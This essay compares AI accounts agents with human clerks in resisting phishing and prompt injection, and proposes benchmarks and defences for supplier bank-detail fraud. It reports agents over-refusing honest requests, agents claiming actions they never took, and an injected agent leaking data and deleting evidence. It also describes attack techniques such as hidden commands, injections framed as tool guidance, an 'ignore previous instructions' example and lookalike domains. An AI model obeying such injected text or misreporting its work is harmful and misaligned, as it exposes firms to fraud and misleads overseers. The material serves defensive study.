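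Security specialists broadly agree that agents have a structural flaw. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security points out that ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted, while browsers with agents let its content shape what they do. Wu and colleagues, who tested browser agents with deceptive pop-ups and forms, also hold that agents' flaws are structural rather than psychological, as people's are.

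But a firm that pays a thief loses the same money whether the cause was an agent's architecture or an employee's inattention, and a flaw that nobody can remove may still cause few losses. The contrast between trainable people and unfixable software is also weaker than The Decoder suggests. Embedded training lowered clicks at San Diego by only 1.7 percentage points, whereas attack success rates on agents have fallen a long way without any change to the basic design. Seven months later, The Decoder reported one such improvement in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which covers the browsing test in which auto mode stopped every attack.

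The architecture matters when choosing which attacks to test. A hidden command has no effect on a clerk, so the human failure rate for injection is practically zero and no agent can beat it. Testing both with only ordinary phishing would make the agent look safer than it is. If an agent fails 1% of the time against phishing and 5% against injection, a thief who knows this will use injection, so the firm should compare that 5% with the clerk's failure rate against whatever works best on clerks. The Decoder's argument therefore rules out a comparison limited to attacks that work on both, but it doesn't rule out one that lets the thief choose the best attack for each.

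Its complaint about responsibility is fair, but it concerns who should fix the problem and pay for the losses. A firm can use its clerks' failure rate as a benchmark when deciding whether to buy an agent and still demand that the developer do much better.

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that because of the same flaw, a firm should assume an attacker could gain direct use of any tool the agent controls. If the firm can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has added protections, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. Even an agent as trustworthy as the clerk could pose too much risk, because a firm may tolerate a small risk of losing one payment but not of losing its whole supplier file.

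David C also recommends reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. Employers don't do this to clerks, who keep access to the payment system while opening the post. Asking what controls a person would have, as OpenAI suggests, would therefore miss one of the strongest protections available for an agent.

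### What people know that models may not

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan think people have defences that language models lack. Their essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) opens with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. They argue that no worker would do it, because people have three layers of defence. Instinct gives them a sense of what is normal and makes them careful about anything they can't undo. Experience with others teaches them whom to trust. Their workplace adds procedures, approvals and someone to ask.

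People also have what the essay calls an interruption reflex, which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off. A model receives all this context only as text, and its developers have trained it to please and to answer confidently, so it "will just make the call" where a worker would ask the boss. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and fall for flattery, appeals to groupthink and false urgency.

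Some evidence suggests that people are harder to manipulate than agents. In Cuvin and colleagues' matched study, claims about what other customers had bought or thought worked on agents at least three times as often as on people. Knowing the other party also helps people spot manipulation. A clerk who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice that a message doesn't sound right, while Varonis' agent had no record of how "Dan" usually behaved.

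But the essay gives no failure rates for people, and it probably overestimates how well they resist manipulation. According to the essay, a thief who poses as a security auditor at the drive-through has only a slim chance of success, yet most of the unwarned employees at Twente handed a stranger their office keys. The essay itself describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants posing as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff. The interruption reflex is also less useful than it sounds, since some of the tax-agency employees stopped to look up the caller and changed their password anyway.

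Newer agents sometimes stop and ask. Claude Opus 4.8 usually did so in Ahmed and colleagues' most demanding test, and OpenAI's Operator either avoided each dark pattern or stopped to ask. Schneier and Raghavan concede that some of the weaknesses they describe result from training choices, and that the missing reflex is an engineering problem. A firm can require approvals and escalation for an agent as easily as for a clerk, because neither depends on instinct.

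Their argument predicts that people will do better than agents, so it is a reason to run the comparison. It also affects the design, because a test that puts strangers in an unfamiliar job removes the clerk's knowledge of the suppliers, which may be the clerk's biggest advantage.

### Whether accountability makes people safer

In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the goal of making an AI agent as trustworthy as a colleague. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025), a software developer, objects that an AI system can't be held accountable. He would lend a friend a logged-in browser "only because there are social consequences if they abuse that trust."

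That explains why people can trust a friend not to steal, but a friend tricked by a thief hasn't abused anyone's trust. Accountability matters here only if the fear of consequences makes people harder to fool, and some evidence suggests it does. Kim, Lee and Kim (2020), in *Deterrent effects of punishment and training on insider security threats*, sent employees fake phishing emails and found that punishment kept those who received it from falling for phishing again. Part of such an effect might appear without punishment, though, since four-fifths of the people who clicked on a phishing email at Hydari's university didn't click on the next one.

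Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested the threat of consequences more directly in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, a study of 4,554 employees. The threat worked at least as well as a lesson, but the researchers attributed this to the reminder to stay alert. Rewards for reporting phishing had no observable benefit. If the reminder explains most of the effect, accountability gives people less of an advantage than Willison implies.

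Punishment also has drawbacks. In a survey of security-awareness professionals, the British research centre CREST found that more than 90% of organisations use sanctions. In its experiment, docking participants' performance pay made them less susceptible to phishing, but it also made them more anxious, increased their mental workload and seemed unfair to them. A brief training message also reduced susceptibility, without those effects. Critics of punishment fear that it also discourages people from reporting their mistakes, which would remove one of a workforce's main advantages over agents.

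Accountability doesn't rule out a human comparison, because any effect it has on employees is already included in their failure rate. If staff know that a mistake at work could cost them their bonus, they should take the test under the same condition. Accountability after a loss is a separate matter. A firm can discipline a careless clerk, but with an agent it needs a contract, agreed beforehand, that states which losses the developer will pay for.

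Willison also says that in application security "99% is a failing grade," because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. Almost every workforce in these studies would also fail by that standard. Employers handle this by making sure one person's mistake can't empty the account, so the standard is a better test of the whole payment system than of the clerk or the agent alone.

### Which employee should be the standard

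The objection that there is no single human level to match is correct, and it rules out using any average score as the benchmark. Click rates at San Diego varied enormously between emails. Kim and colleagues found that people in higher positions were more likely to fall for phishing, whether or not they had received training or punishment. So when an agent escalates an unusual payment, the manager who approves it may be easier to fool than the clerk the agent replaced.

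A firm therefore needs to measure how often the people who would otherwise do the work are fooled by the kinds of messages they are likely to get. Using an ideal employee as the benchmark instead, such as OpenAI's security-aware colleague, is difficult because such employees are hard to identify reliably from eight test emails. At San Diego, 44% of employees never clicked in eight months, but about 36% would have avoided clicking by luck if everyone had been equally vulnerable.

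### A benchmark a firm could use

The objections leave room for a comparison between a particular agent and the employees who do the same job. For the supplier fraud, it could look like this:

| | Accounts clerks | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Their normal work, with its supplier records and payment limits | The same records, rules and limits |
| Ways to check | Phone numbers on file and a manager | Tools that reach the same people |
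| Attacks | Generic ones, then ones tuned on other clerks | Generic ones, then ones tuned on a copy, including injection |
| Failure | Changed account number or released payment, taken from system logs | The same |
| False alarm | Honest request refused or held up past a deadline | The same |
| Report | Warning that reaches the security team, with the time | The same |

The study by He and colleagues, in which agents talk with a con artist, comes closest to this design. However, it tested only agents, and its harder scenarios both gave the attacker more information and made the story harder to check. A firm should vary these two things separately. It could run each fraud with a well-informed thief and a poorly informed one, and with the supplier's number answered honestly, unanswered or answered by an accomplice. These six versions would show whether calling the supplier protects the firm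 even against a well-informed thief.

The results should also include the size of the loss. In Chinese tests by He and colleagues, workplace scams had the lowest success rate of any kind, 31.7%, but the second-highest loss per success. In English, they succeeded 65.0% of the time, so the test should also use the language the firm does business in.

Grading the lures by difficulty is complicated because the NIST Phish Scale measures how hard an email is for people to spot, and the order may differ for agents. The agents Tan and colleagues tested had more trouble with dull follow-ups than with urgent demands. The firm should first try each lure on a few clerks and in a few runs of the agent, then report results separately for lures that are easy for both, hard for both, or hard for only one.

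Tuned attacks can never be perfectly equal, because an attacker can practise on an exact copy of the agent but only on people who resemble the clerk. Criminals have the same advantage, so the test should keep it. Researchers can still equalise the effort, for example by allowing the same number of hours to prepare each set of attacks. Employers may refuse to let anyone aim highly tuned attacks at their staff, as Lain's company did with the fake message from the chief executive. The tuned part of the test would then need accounts clerks who volunteer to work in a simulated office. They would be a little less representative, but their employer would avoid the disruption.

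A fair comparison must include honest requests, because an agent can avoid every fraud by refusing everything. GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of the honest requests in He and colleagues' tests, and 55.0% after they added safety rules. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, two agents rejected a suspicious email and treated each other's agreement as confirmation, without seriously considering that the email might be genuine. They could check who had written it only through the same platforms that an attacker might have taken over.

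People raise false alarms too. According to Infosec Institute's *Inside phishing data*, 68% of the phishing reports from staff in Lain and colleagues' 15-month experiment were accurate. That figure is a share of reports, so it can't be compared directly with the share of honest emails an agent flags. Suppose one in 100 requests to change bank details is fraudulent, and an agent flags every fraud and 5% of the honest requests. Out of 100 requests, it would flag one fraud and about five honest requests, so only about 17% of its warnings would be correct. The benchmark should therefore record every honest request and how each person or agent handled it, not only the warnings.

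A third group, made up of clerks who work with an AI assistant, would be useful. Mascellino reports that attackers already send emails meant to manipulate both the reader and the assistant, and many firms will add an agent to the accounts team long before they replace anyone.

### How many trials the comparison needs

Low failure rates are hard to tell apart. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed in each group is roughly:

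n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference four times out of five. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 trials per group, in which one group would fail about 46 times and the other 23. Larger rates need far fewer trials, even when one is still double the other:

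| True failure rates | Trials per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

An agent can complete 2,300 trials in a day, but getting that many from clerks is harder. If each clerk received eight test emails and responded to each one independently of the others, the study would need about 290 clerks, more than most firms employ. Several firms could pool their results, provided they used the same emails. Phone calls would take longer than emails. The tax agency's auditors expected to make 100 calls in a day or two, and at that speed 2,300 calls would take 23 to 46 days. A firm testing pretexting will probably be able to detect only large differences.

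The agent was tested many times, but attempts in the same scenario tend to have similar results. The beta curve fitted to Opus 5's browsing results without safeguards implies a correlation of about 0.61 between such attempts. With ten attempts per scenario, each provides only 1/(1 + 9 × 0.61), or about 15%, as much information as an independent attempt, so all 1,290 attempts in that test are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Adding new scenarios therefore helps much more than repeating old ones. With correlation this strong, researchers would need about 1,500 scenarios with ten attempts each to distinguish a rate of 2% from 1%.

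A firm may only need to show that its agent isn't much worse than its clerks. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this, because a small study will miss most differences. The firm has to choose in advance how much worse it would accept. If both groups really fail 2% of the time, the firm needs about 2,400 trials per group to show that the agent's failure rate is at most one percentage point higher. This allows a 5% risk of wrongly passing an agent that is a full point worse.

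A result of zero has its own uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For Anthropic's 129 browsing scenarios with auto mode, this gives a limit of 2.3%. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Counting all 1,290 attempts as trials would lower it to 0.23%, but attempts within a scenario are too alike to count separately.

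The 2.3% means that up to about one in 43 similar scenarios could be vulnerable to an attacker with ten tries. A firm whose clerks fail 2% of the time couldn't conclude from the zero alone that the agent is safer, although the clerks' rate would normally come from a single try rather than ten. Smaller tests are even less conclusive. GPT-5.6 complied with none of Tan and colleagues' 82 phishing emails, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Its perfect score on the 11 emails written to the common recipe is compatible with a rate of up to 24%.

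It would take 299 scenarios without a failure to get the limit below 1%, and 2,995 to get it below 0.1%. These limits hold only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what the agent will face. Anthropic selected its browsing scenarios instead of drawing them at random from real work, so the true failure rate for a firm's own agent could be well above 2.3%.

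## Choosing which training methods to carry over

A firm that gives an agent access to its accounts probably already has a programme to protect its clerks from fraud, with a written policy, a yearly course, test emails and rules about who approves a payment. Each of these has a counterpart for agents. Some counterparts work far better than the originals but also fail in ways that staff training doesn't, so the firm has to decide separately whether to carry over each method.

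### Written guidance

Telling employees about scams seems to have little lasting effect, judging by the annual course at San Diego and the leaflet at Twente. For an agent, the equivalent is a page of text in its standing instructions. The software supplies that page with every task, so the guidance can't fade from memory as a course does.

The largest reported effect comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes the company's Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), released in February as version 0.1. The test gives a model a simulated inbox, browser and password vault, and an ordinary task, such as catching up on email before a meeting. The traps include lookalike web addresses and passwords buried in meeting notes, and most contain no planted command. In Help Net Security's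 *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, Meller says the test shows whether agents "walk into attacks on their own, the same way humans do."

1Password then repeated the test after giving each model a security document of about 1,200 words. The introduction to Meller's article says that critical failures, such as leaking a password or paying a fraudster, fell from 65 to 2 across six models. The detailed results cover eight models, each tested three times on 30 scenarios with and without the document, and there the total fell from 287 to 10. Either way, the document removed about 97% of the failures. The average safety scores, which also give credit for warning the user, were as follows:

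| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

The document seems to have worked mainly by making the models check earlier. Without it, Opus 4.6 opened a link to a shared file, typed the user's real password into a fake Microsoft page, and only then told the user that the address was a lookalike. The document includes a rule to work out who controls a web address before opening it, and with that rule Opus 4.6 flagged the link while summarising the inbox. The participants in Zhuo and colleagues' office experiment also knew what to look for but didn't look in time, a problem that a few sentences of instructions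 fixed for the model.

There are good reasons to expect less than a 97% reduction in practice. The same company wrote the test and the remedy. None of the scenarios appear in the document, but the company knew where the models had failed, and some of the rules fit those failures closely. For example, all eight models had forwarded the meeting notes with the passwords in every run, and one of the rules is to read content before sharing it. Nobody rewrote the traps to get around the document, and Meller gives no figure for how many honest requests the models refused after reading it. Still, a gain this large across eight models from three developers is unlikely to come only from rules that closely fit the test.

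Written instructions can also make an agent much easier to fool. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Ron Litvak had 11 models judge 2,000 AI-written emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of standing instructions. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they described an efficient executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays. Litvak calls the instructions behind such failures adversarially optimised, but elsewhere describes the executive-assistant instructions as a natural default for a productivity assistant. A firm could easily write something similar for an agent that processes invoices.

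Telling the agent to put security first is a poor solution, because it made GPT-4o-mini block more than 80% of the honest emails as well. Litvak got much better results by telling models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the link's domain. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 94% of the phishing emails and blocked only 4% of the honest ones. But an attacker can pass the check by buying a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the sender's address and the link. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails that did this. It also blocked 72 out of 100 honest emails that linked to another company's site, as people do when they share a document.

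Litvak argues that narrow instructions can harm models that were already good at detecting phishing. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell from 95% under broader instructions to 75% under instructions that focused on matching domains. However, under the broader instructions it had also blocked 81% of honest emails, so some of the fall may be because it stopped blocking nearly everything, not because it lost skill.

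The same text can also affect two models very differently. Litvak changed the text to let the model block an email that looked suspicious even if the domains matched. With this version, GPT-4o-mini blocked 8% of honest emails and Haiku 4.5 blocked 68%. Written guidance carries over well and probably works better on agents than on people, but a firm should test each version with the exact model it uses and include plenty of its own honest emails in the test.

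### Practice on simulated attacks

Embedded training gives employees practice but barely reduces how often they click phishing links. The counterpart for agents is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Anthropic says it used this method for the browser defences it released with Claude Opus 4.5. The company plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds authoritative or urgent. If other developers do the same, this training may partly explain why the agents Tan and colleagues tested resisted urgent demands better than dull follow-ups.

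OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions by their source. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order as system, developer, user and tool. For the accounts agent, the system instructions are OpenAI's rules, the developer is whoever built the agent, the user is the accounts manager, and the supplier's email arrives through a tool.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that the source at rank i would accept. Starting with the highest rank, the model narrows down its options:

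Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

In other words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one, and otherwise ignores it.

To train this, the OpenAI researchers wrote simple tasks with a rule from a high-ranked source, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model, the attacker, writes a lower-ranked message meant to get the model in training to break the rule, then revises the message based on the model's response, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training responds several times to the final message, a short program checks whether each response kept the rule, and the training process adjusts the model's weights. The attacks get harder as the model improves because the attacker always tests them on the latest version.

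The tasks are simple so that a failure means the model obeyed the wrong source rather than found the work too hard. The researchers graded with a program because a model in training can learn to fool another model that judges it. The later paper *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses programs, which carry out two text-processing instructions to produce a pair of responses for training.

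OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini this way and called the new version GPT-5 Mini-R. It paid 127 people to attack both models, with a bonus for success, and let them keep refining their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained one (52 compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. But the model had trained on the same types of tasks, so the improvement may be smaller for an agent that handles invoices.

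### Why practice works better on a model

Employees get very little practice, since even monthly test emails give a lesson only to those who click. A model can practise on thousands of attacks during training, and a grader scores its response whether it resists the attack or falls for it.

Reinforcement learning also corrects behavior more directly than employee training does. A lesson can help employees only if they read it, remember it and apply it a month later, and most people at San Diego didn't finish reading. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on engagement with a lesson, because the training process uses the score to change the model's weights.

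Finally, a developer has to train a model only once, and every copy of the new version has the improvement. A firm has to train each new employee and loses the benefit when they leave.

This kind of practice carries over better than any other form of training, but most firms can't do it themselves. Only the developer can retrain a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, though a firm can retrain an open one, as He and colleagues did with a small Qwen model.

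Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: ClawdGo*, tried practice without retraining. Their agent took turns as attacker, defender and judge, and saved what it had learned as notes for later sessions. Its average score rose from 80.9 to 96.9 out of 100 over 16 sessions. In a separate five-session test, where the researchers reset its profile each time, it reached only 83.3. The agent set and marked its own exercises, so the scores are weak evidence of how it would cope with a real attacker. But the results suggest that this kind of practice is mostly a way of producing written guidance, with the strengths and weaknesses of any other written guidance.

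### What practice misses

A model can be very good at resisting one kind of attack but vulnerable to others. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in the data that agents read during their tasks and presented them in six ways. GPT-5 followed the instructions 1.2% of the time with the simplest presentation, but 59.1% of the time when they were presented as guidance on which tool to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed that version much less often (32.6%), but followed the instructions 63.2% of the time when they were presented as criteria for its reasoning. A firm that tested both models with only one kind of injection could therefore easily choose the wrong model.

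The model that OpenAI trained on IH-Challenge also improved much more on some tests than on others. Training raised the share of attacks it resisted from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's collection of fixed prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

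Ranking instructions also does little against agent phishing. Suppose the accounts manager has told the agent to keep supplier records up to date, and a thief emails the agent asking it to change a supplier's account number. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's formula, the agent can comply because the request doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction. The firm can create a conflict by adding a developer instruction that bank details may change only after a phone call to the supplier. The agent should then reject an email telling it to skip the call. But if the thief falsely writes that a colleague has already made the call, the email conflicts with no instruction, and ranking can't detect the false claim.

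New models aren't always harder to manipulate than the ones they replace. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, when neither had safeguards. Switching models is a bit like replacing the whole accounts team overnight with people who trained somewhere else. The new team may be better in general but worse at resisting a particular fraud, so a firm that switches models has to test its agent again.

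Practice can also teach a model to refuse too much. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI included tasks in which a request looked forbidden but was allowed, such as revealing a password that the instructions said was not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's average resistance rose slightly, from 94% to 96%, but its score on harmless requests fell from 95% to 83% and its helpfulness on safety-related questions from 77% to 61%. Even with these tasks, GPT-5 Mini-R did slightly worse than the original in ordinary chat, beating an older OpenAI model 66% of the time instead of 71%.

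The self-taught agent in the ClawdGo study developed the same problem. After 63 sessions, it mistook a legitimate skills assessment for an injection and refused to do it, scoring 30 out of 160. An agent like this in an accounts department would leave genuine suppliers unpaid.

### Warnings at the moment of decision

Notes above suspicious emails helped employees far more than any training did. The equivalent for agents is a classifier that flags likely prompt injections, like the probes in Anthropic's later tests. In Anthropic's browser extension, Claude behaves differently from the moment the classifier flags something.

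The quality of the warning matters a great deal. Anthropic's first set of safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 only from 13.8% to 10.8%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.9%. Anthropic improved both the detection and the intervention that follows, and doesn't say how much each contributed. Its attacker had 100 attempts in each environment but combined techniques Anthropic already knew about, so a new kind of attack might succeed more often.

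Warnings carry over well to AI agents because they arrive before the harmful action, which is also why they help people. In both cases, a normal-looking email from a supplier's hijacked account is unlikely to trigger one. A firm could address this by showing the warning whenever an email asks to change bank details, however ordinary the email looks. Clerks might learn to ignore a warning that appears on every such request, so it should tell them exactly what to do next.

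### Reporting and call-back checks

Reporting should be easier for agents than for people. Employees report only a small share of test emails, while a firm can instruct its agent to report every suspicious email it finds. But agents sometimes claim to have taken actions they haven't, so the mail software should send the report automatically whenever the agent flags a message. The security team should ignore any report that exists only in the agent's summary.

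The firm also needs to keep encouraging its staff to report suspicious emails, because copies of one agent may all miss the same one. When even one employee reports an email, the firm could pause every change to bank details until someone has reviewed the report.

Call-back checks can stop the supplier fraud even when the email is perfect, but only if someone makes the call. People and agents both tend to skip such checks, even when a rule requires them. Clearer instructions help some agents a lot, but it is safer for the payment system to block any new account number until someone has recorded the result of a call.

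Litvak concludes that better instructions can't make up for missing information, and recommends giving agents tools such as domain records and lists of approved senders. He retested three models on the ten phishing emails that had been hardest to catch, with instructions to look beyond matching domains. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each accepted nine of them, and Grok 4.1 accepted seven. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as established, although it could not look up the domain's age or owner.

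The accounts agent's most useful source of information is the supplier's existing record. The agent can make the call itself as long as it takes the phone number from that record. But the payment system has to protect the phone number as strictly as the account number. Otherwise, a thief could have the agent change the phone number first and then answer the call.

### Second approval

Many firms require a second person to approve large payments. For an agent, the second approver could be another model. Guo and colleagues had a second copy of GPT-5 Mini-R check each response and block any that broke the ranking of instructions. Human attackers then succeeded in 19 of 268 tasks, compared with 31 of 265 without the check. Their success rate fell by about 40%, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the drop. The check also slowed, but did not stop, the progress of the attacking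 model that OpenAI trained.

The more common plan is to have a person approve what the agent does. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has taken over their agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and asked each to complete three realistic tasks with an agent's help. One agent ranked job candidates after reading a CV that contained a hidden instruction. Another handled email and, because of a malicious message, sent private information out and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual.

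Participants saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

This measure was generous because it counted people who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert could explain what had gone wrong. The exact rates are a little uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, but about three-quarters of people didn't notice the attack even when the software interrupted them at the right moment.

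The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. In a web-search task, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, while in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Approving a change of bank details is more like the email task, because nothing on the screen shows whether the new account belongs to the supplier.

Technical expertise didn't seem to help. IT professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants with every type of warning, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted the agent less during a task noticed more attacks (23% compared with 7%). Li and colleagues see this as a sign that scepticism protects people, but noticing something odd would also reduce their trust.

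The warnings sometimes backfired. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. One said the alert had made them feel safer. Lain and colleagues' training page may have similarly reassured employees.

The participants weren't accounts clerks and had no money at stake, so a real approver might be more careful. But someone who approves dozens of correct payments every day has more reason to stop looking closely. Second approval therefore carries over only if the approver has a source of information that the attacker couldn't have influenced. A manager who just reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" adds very little, while one who phones the supplier first adds a lot, even if they aren't good at spotting a compromised agent.

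### What carries back to people

Some ideas from testing agents could help protect employees better, such as adapting the test to the individual. Tan and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse failures. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 on emails from the basic recipe but 0.95 once the program had learned what worked on it, so a standard test would have missed most of that weakness.

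Employers could adapt their tests to staff in a similar way. An employee who ignores fake login notices but clicks on messages about holidays could get more holiday messages. AI can now write personalised emails cheaply, so cost isn't much of an obstacle. It is unclear whether adapted tests would teach people more than ordinary ones, which teach them very little, but they would at least show which kinds of message each person falls for. The firm would also need to keep sending everyone some standard emails, because click rates can't be compared over time if the test gets harder whenever someone passes.

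Li and colleagues suggest a "security flight simulator", in which people experience an attack through a compromised agent in a safe setting. Among participants who noticed an attack after seeing reminders or alerts, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. But people's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence, as the office-key experiment at Twente showed.

A more valuable lesson is to rely less on vigilance. Developers admit that an agent will sometimes fall for an attack, so they limit the damage it can do, much as employers cap refunds. The training trials justify the same assumption about people. A firm could make every new account number wait two days before the first payment, which gives colleagues time to report the fraud, and could cap that payment. It could also have different people read suppliers' emails and edit their bank details, so that an attacker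 can't succeed by fooling just one clerk. These limits protect the firm equally well whether a person or an agent reads the email.

Employers could also count how many honest requests their staff refuse or delay, as the better tests do for agents. Without that count, a course that made them suspicious of everyone would look like a success.

The table applies each method to the email about the supplier's new account:

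| Method | Does it carry over to agents? | Use against the bank-details fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidance | Yes, and it probably works better than on people, but the effect depends on the wording and the model | Tell the agent that every change needs a call to the number on file, then test it on genuine supplier emails too |
| Practice on simulated attacks | Yes, and much better than on people, but usually only the developer can provide it | Choose a model that resists hidden commands, and test it again after every upgrade |
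| Ranking instructions by source | It has no close counterpart in staff training | Stops an email that says to skip the call, but not one that lies about a call having taken place |
| Warnings at the moment of decision | Yes, with similar strengths and weaknesses | Show one for every request to change bank details, however normal it looks |
| Reporting | Yes, if software sends the report | Pause all changes to bank details as soon as one person or agent reports the email |
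| Call-back checks | Yes, if the payment system enforces them | Lock the account number and the phone number until someone has called the supplier |
| Second approval | Only if the approver has independent information | Have the approver phone the supplier instead of reading the agent's summary |
| Tests adapted to the individual | They come from agent testing and could carry back to people, but their benefit is unproven | Send clerks practice versions of the emails they are most likely to believe |
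| Limits that don't depend on vigilance | Yes, and they work equally well for both | Delay and cap the first payment to any new account |
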